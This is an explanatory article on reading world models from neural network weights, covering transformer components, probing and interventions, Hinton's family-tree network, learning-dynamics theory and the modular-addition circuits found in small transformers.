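# Reading world models from neural network weights, from small networks to DeepSeek

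## Weights, activations and what would count as a world model

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, its weights (or parameters). An engineer chooses the form of the calculation, and training then adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody decides what any particular weight should stand for. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out what the weights stand for by studying the calculation inside a trained network as well as its answers. One of the field's oldest questions is whether a network trained on data from some domain, such as a board game or the streets of a city, acquires a model of that domain, and whether a person could read the model off the weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), traces work of this kind back to Geoffrey Hinton's small networks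 of 1986.

### Weights and activations

The simplest networks consist of layers. A layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of weights b (the biases), and passes each entry of the result through a nonlinear function σ. This function is usually the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. One layer therefore computes σ(Wx + b), in the notation of *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026). A deep network feeds each layer's output into the next.

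A neuron with weights 2 and −1 and no bias computes 2·3 − 1·1 = 5 on the inputs 3 and 1. On the inputs 1 and 4 it computes −2, which ReLU turns into 0. The 5 and the 0 are activations, which exist only while the network processes a particular input. The weights stay the same for every input. Reading weights is therefore attractive because it can support claims about inputs nobody has tried, while claims based on activations depend on the inputs somebody chose to run. The drawback is that a large model has billions of unlabeled weights.

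### The parts of a transformer

Language models such as DeepSeek's are transformers, and so are many of the smaller networks researchers have studied. A transformer works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or, in a network trained on a game, moves. An embedding matrix E turns each token into a vector, which has 768 numbers in the base version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total at each position in the text. Each layer computes something from the total and adds the result back in. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix U converts the total into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. Since each part of the network changes the stream only by adding to it, the logits can be written as a sum with separate terms for the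 embedding, each attention head and each feed-forward block. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives this sum in full.

Attention heads move information between positions. Each head has four matrices, Q (query), K (key), V (value) and O (output). Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that these matrices act only in pairs. The product QᵀK determines which positions the head reads from. If x and y are the residual-stream vectors at two positions, the first position's score for the second is xᵀQᵀKy. Softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to one, and the second position's share sets how much the first draws on it. The product OV determines what information the head moves. The head adds OVy, multiplied by that share, to the residual stream at the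 first position.

Further multiplication gives matrices that relate tokens directly to other tokens. EᵀQᵀKE is a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, and its entries give how strongly one token attends to another. UOVE is a table of the same size that gives how attending to one token raises or lowers the logit of another. The shortest product, UE, skips the heads and helps store statistics about word pairs, such as "Obama" after "Barack". All these tables can be computed from the weights alone. Elhage and colleagues also multiply the output matrix of one layer by the input matrix of a later one. They call the resulting entries virtual weights, because they link two layers that the architecture does not connect directly.

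Feed-forward blocks work on one position at a time. Each neuron in a block takes a weighted sum of the residual stream, applies the nonlinearity, and adds its own output vector to the stream in proportion to the result. One can think of the input weights as a pattern detector and of the output vector as what the block writes when the pattern turns up. The nonlinearity stops anyone from collapsing the block into a single matrix product. Elhage and colleagues left these blocks out of the models they took apart, having had much less success with them, and called the omission a major weakness of the work. (Real transformers also rescale the stream before each part. That step folds into the neighbouring weights, apart from a scaling factor that varies with the input.)

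### What would count as a world model

A ReLU network computes a function made of flat pieces, and Freeborn grants that training one is, literally, curve fitting. But a fitted curve can still capture real regularities of a domain compactly enough to predict new cases. A network that does this is usually said to have a "world model", though the term's meaning varies by field. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) describes how reinforcement-learning researchers use it for the learned rules by which an agent imagines what will happen next, while in computer vision it often means a generator of video or 3D scenes.

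*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes a definition that experimenters can test. Some process of observation produces data X from a world W, and the network maps X to outputs Y. Z is the network's activations at a point between X and Y. The network contains a world model M if there are two simple functions, one from W to a simplified state M and one from Z to M, such that going directly from W to M gives the same answer as going through X and Z. In the paper's example, W is a living room, X is what a robot vacuum cleaner's camera picks up, and M is the robot's state on a floor plan.

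Much depends here on what counts as "simple". If any function of the activations were allowed, an experimenter could always find a "model" of something, so the permitted class has to be fixed beforehand. The map from the activations is usually required to be linear. The requirement for the map from the real world may be no more exact than "whatever a human labeller can judge quickly", which Li and colleagues concede is vague. Their worked example is a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. M is the reviewer's sentiment, and the map from Z to M just selects that neuron.

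Further conditions rule out trivial cases:

- The model must be *learned*: no equally simple function may recover M directly from the input data. This is stricter than it looks. Plain counts of which words occur near which already contain a rough linear model of some facts about geography, so finding the locations of places in a language model's activations does not yet show that the network learned them.
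- It must be *emergent*, meaning that no simple function recovers M from the output either. A network trained to label sentiment has to represent sentiment somewhere, and finding it there is no news.
- It must be *causal*: some aspect of the output has to depend on M in a predictable way. When Radford's group held the sentiment neuron at one, the network produced favourable text, and when they held it at zero, unfavourable text.

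If M determines the output entirely, the model is causally complete. Li and colleagues think this is possible for small synthetic tasks but unlikely for ChatGPT. They speculate that the most anyone can hope for in general-purpose systems is a *local* world model, which operates on some inputs and not on others.

Under this definition, accuracy alone doesn't show that a network has a world model, because a lookup table could predict every board position in tic-tac-toe without containing a model of the game. The definition also allows approximate models, so a network can meet it while using rules of thumb for many of its outputs, as researchers found with a network trained on moves from the board game Othello.

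Li and colleagues' definition requires only that the network represent the current state. They put off the question of how an action changes that state. Other definitions include this. *World Models* (2026), a survey, defines a world model by how an environment evolves and how that evolution depends on an agent's actions. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) writes the next state as f(S, A), a function of the present state S and the action A. The function f is called a transition model, and a network that has both a state and a transition model has a world model in the stronger sense. In chess, the state is the position shown in a photograph of the board, and the transition model includes how a bishop moves.

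### Decoding a state, using it, computing it

People who say that a network has a world model may mean any of three things, each of which needs different evidence: that a researcher can decode a state from the activations, that the network uses that state to produce its output, or that the weights show how the network computes and updates the state.

Researchers use a probe to test whether a network's activations contain information about the domain. They run the network on many inputs, record the activations, and train a small separate model to predict some fact about the domain from them. Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Emergent World Beliefs* with a GPT-2-style model trained on more than two million simulated poker hands. A linear probe identified the rank of a player's hand (a pair, say) about 80% of the time, and a two-layer nonlinear probe about 98%. A similar nonlinear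 probe estimated the hand's chance of winning, and its estimates correlated at 0.59 with values from simulation. The cards determine the rank, so the nonlinear probe may be more accurate because it works out part of the rank from cards recorded in the activations. These results also don't show whether the model uses rank to predict the next token.

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews checks on probing results. In one, John Hewitt and Percy Liang replace the labels with random ones and retrain the probe. If it still scores well, it is memorising. Linear probes tend to do better on this check than nonlinear ones. But passing it doesn't show that the network uses the property the probe recovers. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that networks encoded a property that was pure noise for their task, and that probes recovered it considerably above chance. For this reason,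 *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses.

An intervention tests whether the network uses the state it appears to represent. The experimenter changes the activation that supposedly stands for the state and checks whether the output changes as it would if the world had been different. The sentiment neuron passed this test. A failure is harder to interpret, because another part of the network may have compensated, or the experimenter may have edited only one of several layers that hold the state. Even when a direction steers a behaviour, Barez and colleagues warn, it may be just one of several structures behind it. A successful edit also doesn't explain how the network arrived at the state.

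Seeing a network's transition model directly requires reading its weights. If researchers can identify the matrix that computes the new state from the old one, they can work out what the model will do on sequences of moves that nobody has run. But weights alone don't show which inputs occur in practice, and a tidy-looking matrix may have little effect on the output, so a reading of the weights needs an intervention to support it. It also depends on recognising the matrix in the first place.

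### Four rooms in a ring

Suppose four rooms, numbered 0 to 3, stand in a ring, and the only action is to step into the next room. Write "in room 0" as (1, 0, 0, 0), "in room 1" as (0, 1, 0, 0), and so on. The transition model is then a 4×4 shift matrix T:

```
 0   0   0   1
 1   0   0   0
 0   1   0   0
 0   0   1   0
```

A reader who knows that columns stand for the current room and rows for the next room can read the transitions directly from the matrix. The first column has its 1 in the second row, so room 0 leads to room 1. The last column has its 1 in the first row, so room 3 leads back to room 0.

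Now suppose that a network holds the same knowledge in other coordinates. The following matrix R rotates four-dimensional space:

```
 0.2  −0.4  −0.4  −0.8
 0.4   0.2  −0.8   0.4
 0.4   0.8   0.2  −0.4
 0.8  −0.4   0.4   0.2
```

Room 0 becomes (0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.8) and room 1 becomes (−0.4, 0.2, 0.8, −0.4). The transition matrix becomes RTRᵀ, which works out as:

```
 0.24   0.48  −0.72  −0.44
−0.12  −0.24  −0.64   0.72
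−0.08   0.84   0.24   0.48
−0.96   0.08  −0.12  −0.24
```

The second matrix preserves all the information in the first. Multiplying it by the new vector for room 0 gives exactly the new vector for room 1. A network built on the second matrix would make the same predictions as one built on the first, but hardly anyone would guess from its sixteen numbers that it describes a ring of rooms.

A change of coordinates doesn't alter a matrix's eigenvalues, which are the numbers λ for which the matrix sends some nonzero vector v to λv. Both matrices have the eigenvalues 1, i, −1 and −i, the four numbers whose fourth power is 1. The vectors do change. For the eigenvalue 1, the vector is (1, 1, 1, 1) in the original coordinates, with equal weight on every room, and (−1.4, 0.2, 1, 1) in the rotated ones. A reader can work out from the eigenvalues that four is the smallest number of steps that brings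 every state back to where it began, but not which vector is room 0 or which way round the walk goes, since walking backwards has the same eigenvalues.

In a transformer, the missing information can come from the embedding and the unembedding. If the embedding turns room names into the rotated vectors and the unembedding turns those vectors back into names, the product of these two matrices and the matrix between them is the original table of zeros and ones. Such token-to-token products are therefore worth computing, and *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) bases its spectral analysis on them. Between the embedding and the unembedding, the residual stream has no preferred axes. Rotating it, together with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so a single entry in one of those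 matrices means nothing by itself.

Rotating the coordinates does matter for neurons, because the nonlinearity acts on each number separately. ReLU leaves room 1 unchanged in the original coordinates, where it is (0, 1, 0, 0), but in the rotated coordinates it turns (−0.4, 0.2, 0.8, −0.4) into (0, 0.2, 0.8, 0), which is none of the four rooms. Without ReLU, a later matrix could have undone the rotation. Reordering the neurons and rescaling each by a positive factor are about the only changes that ReLU doesn't disrupt. Researchers call such a set of axes a privileged basis, and Ferrando and colleagues expect it to make individual neurons more likely to mean something on their own. But training may still settle on axes that match no concept a person would recognise.

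### More features than dimensions

The ring of rooms is an easy case in one respect, because there are four dimensions for its four rooms. Real networks seem to represent far more properties than they have dimensions. A feature is a direction in activation space that stands for one recognisable property. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then recover the list through a ReLU. When the features were active most of the time, the networks gave each of the most important ones its own dimension and dropped the rest. When the features were rarely active, the networks represented more of them than there were dimensions by using directions that were not all perpendicular, an arrangement called superposition.

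Five features can be represented in two dimensions by five arrows of length 1 drawn from a point, 72 degrees apart. If one feature switches on at strength 1, the reading is 1 along its own arrow, 0.31 along the two neighbouring arrows and −0.81 along the other two. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and applying ReLU leaves only the true feature, at 0.69. If two features that are not neighbours switch on together at strength 1, the result for each is 1 − 0.81 − 0.31, which is below zero, so ReLU removes both, while the feature between them, which is off, comes out at 0.31. The arrangement is useful as long as such collisions are rare.

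Overlaps between features appear as entries in the weight matrices. In the five-arrow case, the feature-to-feature table should have ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, but every off-diagonal entry is 0.31 or −0.81, linking unrelated features. No rotation removes these entries, because five directions cannot all be perpendicular in two dimensions. Individual neurons also often respond to several unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues estimated in 2021 that the first half of a 50-layer transformer contains 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. A large virtual weight in such a model may record something about the world, or it may be an interference weight, a by-product of fitting so much into so few dimensions that does not improve the model's predictions and may worsen them.

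## Hinton's family-tree network, read by eye

In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) trained a network small enough that he could draw its weights on a page and read some of them by eye. The domain was two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian, with twelve people each. In the English tree, Christopher and Penelope have two children, Arthur and Victoria, and Andrew and Christine have two, James and Jennifer. Victoria is married to James, and their children are Colin and Charlotte. Arthur is married to Margaret and Jennifer to Charles, and the tree doesn't include Margaret's or Charles's parents. In the Italian tree, Roberto takes Christopher's place, Pierro takes Andrew's, and so on.

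A fact has the form person, relationship, person, as in "Colin, mother, Victoria". With twelve relationships (father, mother, husband, wife, son, daughter, uncle, aunt, brother, sister, nephew, niece) the trees contain 104 facts. The network receives the first two terms and has to produce the third, or all the right answers if there are several, as with Colin's two aunts. Hinton trained it on 100 of the facts and held back four. The layers were these:

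```
24 person units        →  6 units
                                   →  12 units  →  6 units  →  24 person units
12 relationship units  →  6 units
```

Each of the 24 people has one input unit, and exactly one of these units is on at a time (one-hot input). The input therefore doesn't indicate that Colin and Charlotte are siblings, or even that both are English. Every later unit adds up its weighted inputs to get x, then outputs 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), a number between 0 and 1. All the information the network uses about the first person has to pass through a bottleneck of six such units.

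Training took 1,500 sweeps through the facts and used back-propagation, which works out how the error would change with each weight and then adjusts all the weights to reduce it. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, *Nature*, 1986) presented the same experiment to demonstrate the procedure.

### Black and white rectangles

The weight display has one panel for each of the six person units. Each panel contains 24 rectangles, one for each person's input. A rectangle is white if the weight is positive and black if it is negative, and its area shows the weight's size. The twelve English people are in the top row, and each Italian is directly below their English counterpart.

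In the panel for unit 1, the main contrast is between the two rows, so the unit mostly encodes nationality. Most of the other units ignore nationality, so an English person and their Italian counterpart get very similar patterns of activity. Unit 2 encodes generation, with intermediate activity for the middle generation. Unit 6 encodes a person's branch of the family. Hinton doesn't offer a reading of units 3, 4 and 5.

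None of the six units encodes a person's sex, which Hinton found surprising at first. He explains that the relationship alone determines the sex of the answer, since a father is always a man, so the first person's sex is redundant. A second display, which shows the weights from the relationship inputs, supports this because one of its six units encodes only the sex of the answer. He adds that a relationship like "spouse" would have made the first person's sex more useful to encode. What the units represent therefore depends on the questions in the training set as well as on the families.

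Weight decay also made the weights easier to read. After every update, the training program shrank each weight by 0.2%, so a weight stayed large only if reducing the error kept making it larger again. As Rumelhart and colleagues explain, the final size of a weight then indicates how useful it is. Training took longer with decay; without it, 573 sweeps had been enough to make the error negligible. Decay also sometimes split work between two units that one could have done alone, because two weights of half the size have a smaller sum of squares than one full-sized weight.

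### A fact the network never saw

Hinton shows the four held-out answers as dots on a picture of the output units and doesn't name them in the text. Suppose, for illustration, that one held-out case was "Jennifer, father, Andrew".

Training still includes five other facts about Jennifer, which give her husband, mother, brother, nephew and niece. These can set her incoming weights so that the bottleneck represents her as English, of the middle generation and in Andrew's branch. Facts about other people's fathers can set the weights for "father". For example, the father of James, who matches Jennifer on all three features, is Andrew, and the father of Angela, her Italian counterpart, is Pierro. The later layers can fit all of these facts with a few general rules. The father of someone in the middle generation is a man in the oldest generation, with the same nationality and branch. Of the four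 English people in the oldest generation, only Andrew and Christine are in Jennifer's branch, and only Andrew is a man.

Hinton calls a rule like this a micro-inference because it infers some features of the answer from some features of the question. A network that relied on direct correlations between people would get the held-out fact wrong. Jennifer appeared in training with other answers but never with Andrew, so the correlation between the two is negative.

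Hinton trained the network twice, from different random weights. One run got all four held-out facts right and the other got three, where "right" meant that the correct output was above 0.5 and every other output below it. In the four test cases he displays, the correct person's counterpart in the other tree was also slightly active. We would expect this kind of error if most of the bottleneck units ignore nationality, but eight answers are a small sample.

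### Broad distinctions before fine ones

Nobody told the network that generation or branch mattered, and Hinton wrote that he knew of no general theory of how a set of examples should be used to generalise. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2019), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, worked out what training finds in a simpler case, a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity. The input x is an item, such as a canary, and the output is a list of its properties:

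```
ŷ = W² W¹ x
```

(The superscripts number the matrices.) A single matrix could compute anything this network can, but the network learns differently because the change in each of its two matrices depends on the current value of the other.

Let Σ be the average of yxᵀ over the training examples, which is a table of properties against items. A singular value decomposition writes any such table as a sum of simple pieces called modes, s·uvᵀ. In each mode, v gives every item a score, u gives every property a score, and the singular value s says how strong the pattern is. Saxe and colleagues show that the product W²W¹ is made of the same modes throughout training. Only their strengths change, each growing from a tiny starting value a₀ towards s according to

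```
τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)
```

where τ is a time constant that gets longer as the learning rate gets smaller. Growth is slow at first because a is small, then fast, and it stops when a reaches s. The time a mode needs is roughly (τ/s)·ln(s/ε), where ε is both the starting strength and the remaining gap at which one counts the mode as learned. Strong modes therefore come first. The result assumes a small learning rate, small random starting weights and uncorrelated inputs, and one-hot items shown equally often meet the last condition.

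The example in Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli's *Supplementary Information* has four items and seven properties:

```
             canary  salmon  oak  rose
grows          1       1      1     1
moves          1       1      0     0
has roots      0       0      1     1
flies          1       0      0     0
swims          0       1      0     0
has bark       0       0      1     0
has petals     0       0      0     1
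```

The modes can be worked out by hand, up to a common scale factor. The last column shows when each mode reaches half its final strength if a₀ is 0.001.

| Mode | Item scores (before normalising) | s | Half-strength at |
|---|---|---|---|
| What all four share | 1, 1, 1, 1 | √7 ≈ 2.65 | 1.49τ |
| Animal or plant | 1, 1, −1, −1 | √3 ≈ 1.73 | 2.15τ |
| Canary or salmon | 1, −1, 0, 0 | 1 | 3.45τ |
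| Oak or rose | 0, 0, 1, −1 | 1 | 3.45τ |

The network therefore separates animals from plants well before it separates a canary from a salmon. In between, it mistakenly gives "salmon flies" a positive score. This score is the sum of contributions from the first three modes, which end up at 1/4, 1/4 and −1/2. The two positive contributions grow first, so the score rises to about 0.38 before falling back to zero. Saxe and colleagues compare such errors to children's false beliefs, such as the belief that worms have bones. A network with a single weight matrix doesn't make these errors, because all its modes approach their final strengths at the same rate.

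The same mathematics shows that the product of the weight matrices, W²W¹, is worth reading. As in the ring of rooms, the hidden units of a linear network are determined only up to a rotation, which cancels in the product. In one simulation, Saxe and colleagues hid three categories in a noisy table of 1,000 items and 1,600 properties and trained a network on it. They then decomposed the product of the trained weights, found three strong modes, and sorted the rows and columns by their scores on those modes, which made the categories visible as blocks. Unlike Hinton's display, which works only if somebody already knows how to arrange the people, this method finds the arrangement from the weights.

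A category has to be big or clear enough to be learned at all. The condition is that

```
C = [(p − q)² / q(1 − q)] · KₒKf / √(NₒNf)
```

must exceed 1. Here p is the probability of a category's properties in its members, q is the background probability, Kₒ and Kf are the numbers of items and properties in the category, and Nₒ and Nf are the totals. If the first factor is 1, a category of 40 items and 40 properties just passes in that table, with C at about 1.26.

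But the fully trained linear network is the best linear fit to its data, so anyone with the data could have found the same modes by decomposing the table, without training a network.

### What the linear theory leaves out

A linear network also can't end up with the overlap between the English and Italian families. Lampinen, Hsu and McClelland show this in *Analogies Emerge from Learning Dynamics in Neural Networks* with a small task that has the same structure in Latin and Greek letters, with separate inputs and outputs for each alphabet. Every mode that distinguishes letters within one alphabet has zero weight on the other. A linear network starts to learn the analogy partway through training, because that briefly reduces the error, and then has to unlearn it.

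With a ReLU on the outputs, the network kept the analogy in about 75% of runs. It did this by producing the same pattern of differences for both alphabets and pushing the wrong alphabet's outputs to zero or below, so that the ReLU set them to zero. This solution needs one mode fewer than the linear one. The linear theory explains well why broad distinctions come first, but the sharing between the two family trees depends on a nonlinearity.

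Lampinen and colleagues also trained 100 networks on the family trees, each from a different starting point. Each network had one hidden layer of twelve units and separate relationship inputs for each family. The structure was too rich to judge by eye, so they decomposed the first layer's weights into modes and tested whether each mode treated the two families alike. All 100 networks had at least one mode that did so more than chance would explain, and the median network had four.

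Modes that matched the families in a different way were about as common. If one tree is flipped left to right and all the sexes are swapped, the trees still match, but Jennifer's counterpart is Emilio instead of Angela. Such a mode would look like noise in a display with Angela printed under Jennifer. This ambiguity was more limited in Hinton's network because both families used the same relationship inputs, and "father" had to lead to a man in each.

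### What the six units show

One-hot input made the reading unusually complete. Because only one person is on at a time, the total input to a bottleneck unit is that person's weight plus the unit's bias, so 24 weights and a bias determine everything the unit does. Drawing the weights therefore gives the same information as running all 24 people through the network. This is no longer true in the next layer, where a unit's inputs are other units and don't have names. Even with six units and labelled weights, the reading was much easier because Hinton knew the family trees and could put counterparts next to each other.

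Whether the bottleneck meets Li and colleagues' condition that a world model be learned depends on which functions count as simple. If all linear functions do, generation does not meet the condition, because a linear function can compute it directly from the input, using each person's generation as the weight on that person's input unit. If only picking out a single unit counts, as with the sentiment neuron, generation meets the condition, because unit 2 encodes it and no input unit does.

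The evidence that the network uses these features is stronger for the six units together than for any one of them, because all information about the first person must pass through those six units to reach the output. But Hinton didn't switch off unit 2, or set it to its value for another generation and check whether the answer moved up or down the tree.

A relationship in a family tree acts on a person much as an action acts on a state, although the tree doesn't change over time. For example, "father" takes Jennifer to Andrew. The rule that "father" moves up one generation and stays in the same branch would be the counterpart of a transition model. That rule has to be in the weights after the bottleneck. Neither of the 1986 papers displays those weights, and the evidence for the rule is the seven held-out answers that the network got right.

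## Modular addition, an algorithm recovered from the weights

Arithmetic is a better task than Hinton's family trees for finding the rule itself in the weights, because the whole task fits in a table and mathematicians understand it completely. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add modulo 113 (add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113), then worked out how it did this.

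The input is "a b =", with each number one-hot encoded, and the network's answer is the number with the highest logit at the equals sign. The network has one layer, with a residual stream of 128 numbers, four attention heads and 512 ReLU neurons. It was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of the training pairs right while failing on the rest, and its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

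### Adding on a clock face

The method the network learned is easiest to follow on a 12-hour clock. Put hour h at an angle of 30h degrees, so that it becomes the point (cos 30h°, sin 30h°). Then 8 is at 240° and 5 is at 150°, and the standard identities for adding angles give the point for their sum:

```
cos(240° + 150°) = cos 240°·cos 150° − sin 240°·sin 150° = 0.43 + 0.43 = 0.87
sin(240° + 150°) = sin 240°·cos 150° + cos 240°·sin 150° = 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50
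```

The point (0.87, 0.50) is at 30°, which is 1 o'clock. Nothing has to handle the wrap-around, because 390° and 30° are the same angle. To choose an answer, give each hour c the score

```
0.87·cos 30c° + 0.50·sin 30c° = cos(30°·(8 + 5 − c))
```

The score is 1 for the right answer, 0.87 for the hours on either side of it, and −1 for 7 o'clock. An embedding can look up the sines and cosines of the inputs, and a matrix can compute the scores from the point. Only multiplying the sines and cosines of one number by those of the other needs a nonlinearity.

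The right answer leads by only 0.13, and with 113 numbers on the circle the lead shrinks to 0.0015. The network could magnify that lead with very large weights, but weight decay penalises large weights. A better solution is to use several circles. On a circle of frequency k, each step of one hour turns the point by k times 30°. Adding the scores from frequencies 1 and 5 gives this:

| Steps from the right answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
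|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.87 | −1 |
| Frequency 5 | 1 | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.87 | −1 |
| Sum | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

The lead is now 1. The waves agree at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere.

With a prime modulus like 113, switching to another single frequency doesn't help, because it produces the same 113 scores in a different order. At frequency 14, for example, the highest-scoring wrong answers are 8 steps from the right one and score 0.998, since 14 × 8 is one less than 113. At frequency 35, those same answers score −0.990. Numbers 16 steps away score high at both frequencies, so a third frequency is useful too.

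### From the embedding to the logits

Nanda and colleagues started with the embedding matrix. Each of its 128 rows assigns a number to every token from 0 to 112. A Fourier transform rewrites each row as a constant plus waves of 56 frequencies, which are also the patterns that belong to the eigenvalues of a cyclic shift. An unstructured matrix would contain some of every frequency, but this one had appreciable amounts of only six, and the rest of the network made significant use of five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The embedding therefore places each number on five circles.

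In each attention head, the equals sign's score for a number depends only on which number it is, because the equals sign is the same in every input. Multiplying the embedding, key and query matrices gives a lookup table with 113 entries for each head, and a single wave explains between 92% and 99% of the variance in each table. In two of the heads, the OV matrices carry mainly the same frequency as that wave. A head multiplies what it moves by its attention share, so the outputs of these two include products such as cos(wa)·cos(wb), where w is 2π/113 times the frequency. The other two heads appear only to strengthen the embedding.

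The researchers ran the network on all 12,769 input pairs and fitted formulas to the neurons' activations. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with sines, cosines and their pairwise products at one frequency explained over 85% of the variance.

The last step goes back to the weights. The residual stream's direct path around the feed-forward block turned out to matter little, so the product of the block's output matrix and the unembedding gives nearly the whole route from neurons to logits. This 113 × 512 matrix is almost exactly a sum of ten patterns, a sine and a cosine over the possible answers for each of the five frequencies. What the ten leave out has less than 0.55% of the matrix's norm. Each pattern goes with one direction in the space of neuron activations, and along those directions the activations follow cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)), with 93% to 98% of the variance explained. The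 matrix multiplies these by cos(wc) and sin(wc) and adds them up, which gives each candidate answer c the logit

```
logit(c) ≈ Σ αₖ·cos(wₖ(a + b − c)),    wₖ = 2πk/113
```

for some constants αₖ. This formula accounts for 95% of the variance in the logits.

### Removing everything else

To test this interpretation, Nanda and colleagues changed parts of the calculation and measured the loss. A network that gave all 113 answers equal probability would have a loss of 4.73.

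| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons' activations with the fitted formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neuron activations | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |

Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits also raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Keeping only the parts of the network that this reading explains slightly improves its performance, so the rest seems to be noise. Four more networks trained from other random starts used the same method with three or four frequencies, which differed from run to run. Networks trained with the moduli 53 and 109 also used this method.

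The researchers also used the key frequencies to look for the method in earlier versions of the network. It began to form after about 1,400 sweeps, thousands of sweeps before accuracy on unseen pairs rose, so a test of accuracy alone would have missed it during that time. Accuracy jumped as weight decay removed the memorised answers. Barez and colleagues report a related explanation by Vikrant Varma's group, in which a memorising circuit and a generalising one compete and weight decay favours the more efficient one.

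### The Clock and the Pizza

The researchers read the embedding, the attention tables and the final map from the weights. For the neurons, they fitted formulas to the activations without explaining how the feed-forward weights produce those activations. Later disputes have mostly been about how the network combines the two numbers, a step that depends on the neurons.

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two similar transformers to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention and seemed to add angles as above, a method they call the Clock. The other had constant attention, so its attention layer could only average the two embedded numbers. On the 12-hour clock, the average of the points for 8 and 5 is (−0.68, −0.18), inside the circle at 195°. Doubling that angle gives 390°, which is 1 o'clock again. The midpoint of 12 and 1 is on the opposite side of the centre,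 at 15°, and doubling its angle also gives 1 o'clock. Zhong and colleagues call this method the Pizza because the midpoints of all pairs with the same sum fall in two opposite slices of the circle.

The Pizza fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 7 and 1 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 8 and 2, although the sums differ. The failure shows up as an extra factor in the logits:

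```
Clock:   cos(w(a + b − c))
Pizza:   |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))
```

When the researchers reduced the constant-attention network's embedding to a single circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its logits and the Clock formula about 75%. The network's accuracy rose from 32.8% with one circle to 91.4% with three, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The network with ordinary attention got every sum right with three circles.

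A ReLU layer has no obvious way to double an angle. Zhong and colleagues confirmed that theirs did so by trying every input. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found out how from the weights. Each neuron's input weights have a phase φ, which fixes where on the circle it responds most strongly, and its output weights have a phase that fixes which answers it favours. The output phase is almost exactly twice the input phase. Since the phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle, summing over the neurons approximates an integral over φ from −π to π:

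```
∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ  =  (2/3)·cos(w(a + b − c))
```

Each neuron contributes the area of one rectangle under the curve. The pattern held in another 150 transformers. Yip and colleagues also found weaker waves at twice each key frequency, which help with the input pairs where the Pizza algorithm fails.

### One method or two

Two papers from 2025 argue that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of the same algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compares the networks to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. On the 12-hour clock, frequency 3 returns to the same point every four hours, so it gives the remainder after division by 4, and frequency 4 gives the remainder after division by 3. The sum 8 + 5 leaves a remainder of 1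 in both cases, and 1 o'clock is the only hour that does. With a prime modulus such as 113, which has no smaller factors to use this way, each neuron responds to a band of numbers close together on its circle, and the bands for different frequencies overlap at the right answer. The researchers had first expected networks to use exact remainders wherever the modulus allowed it, but found no meaningful difference between neurons that did and neurons that didn't.

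They also prove that, if the neurons follow such waves, m random frequencies are enough for the right answer to lead every other by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, whenever

```
m > [2·ln n − 2·ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1]
```

where n is the modulus. For n = 113, ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 3.9. Four frequencies therefore give at least even odds of a lead above 0.4, compared with 0.0015 for one. The number needed grows only with the logarithm of n, which fits the three to five that Nanda and colleagues found in networks of the same design. Yet networks with one hidden layer and no trained embedding learn all the available frequencies, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why an embedding or a second layer changes this.

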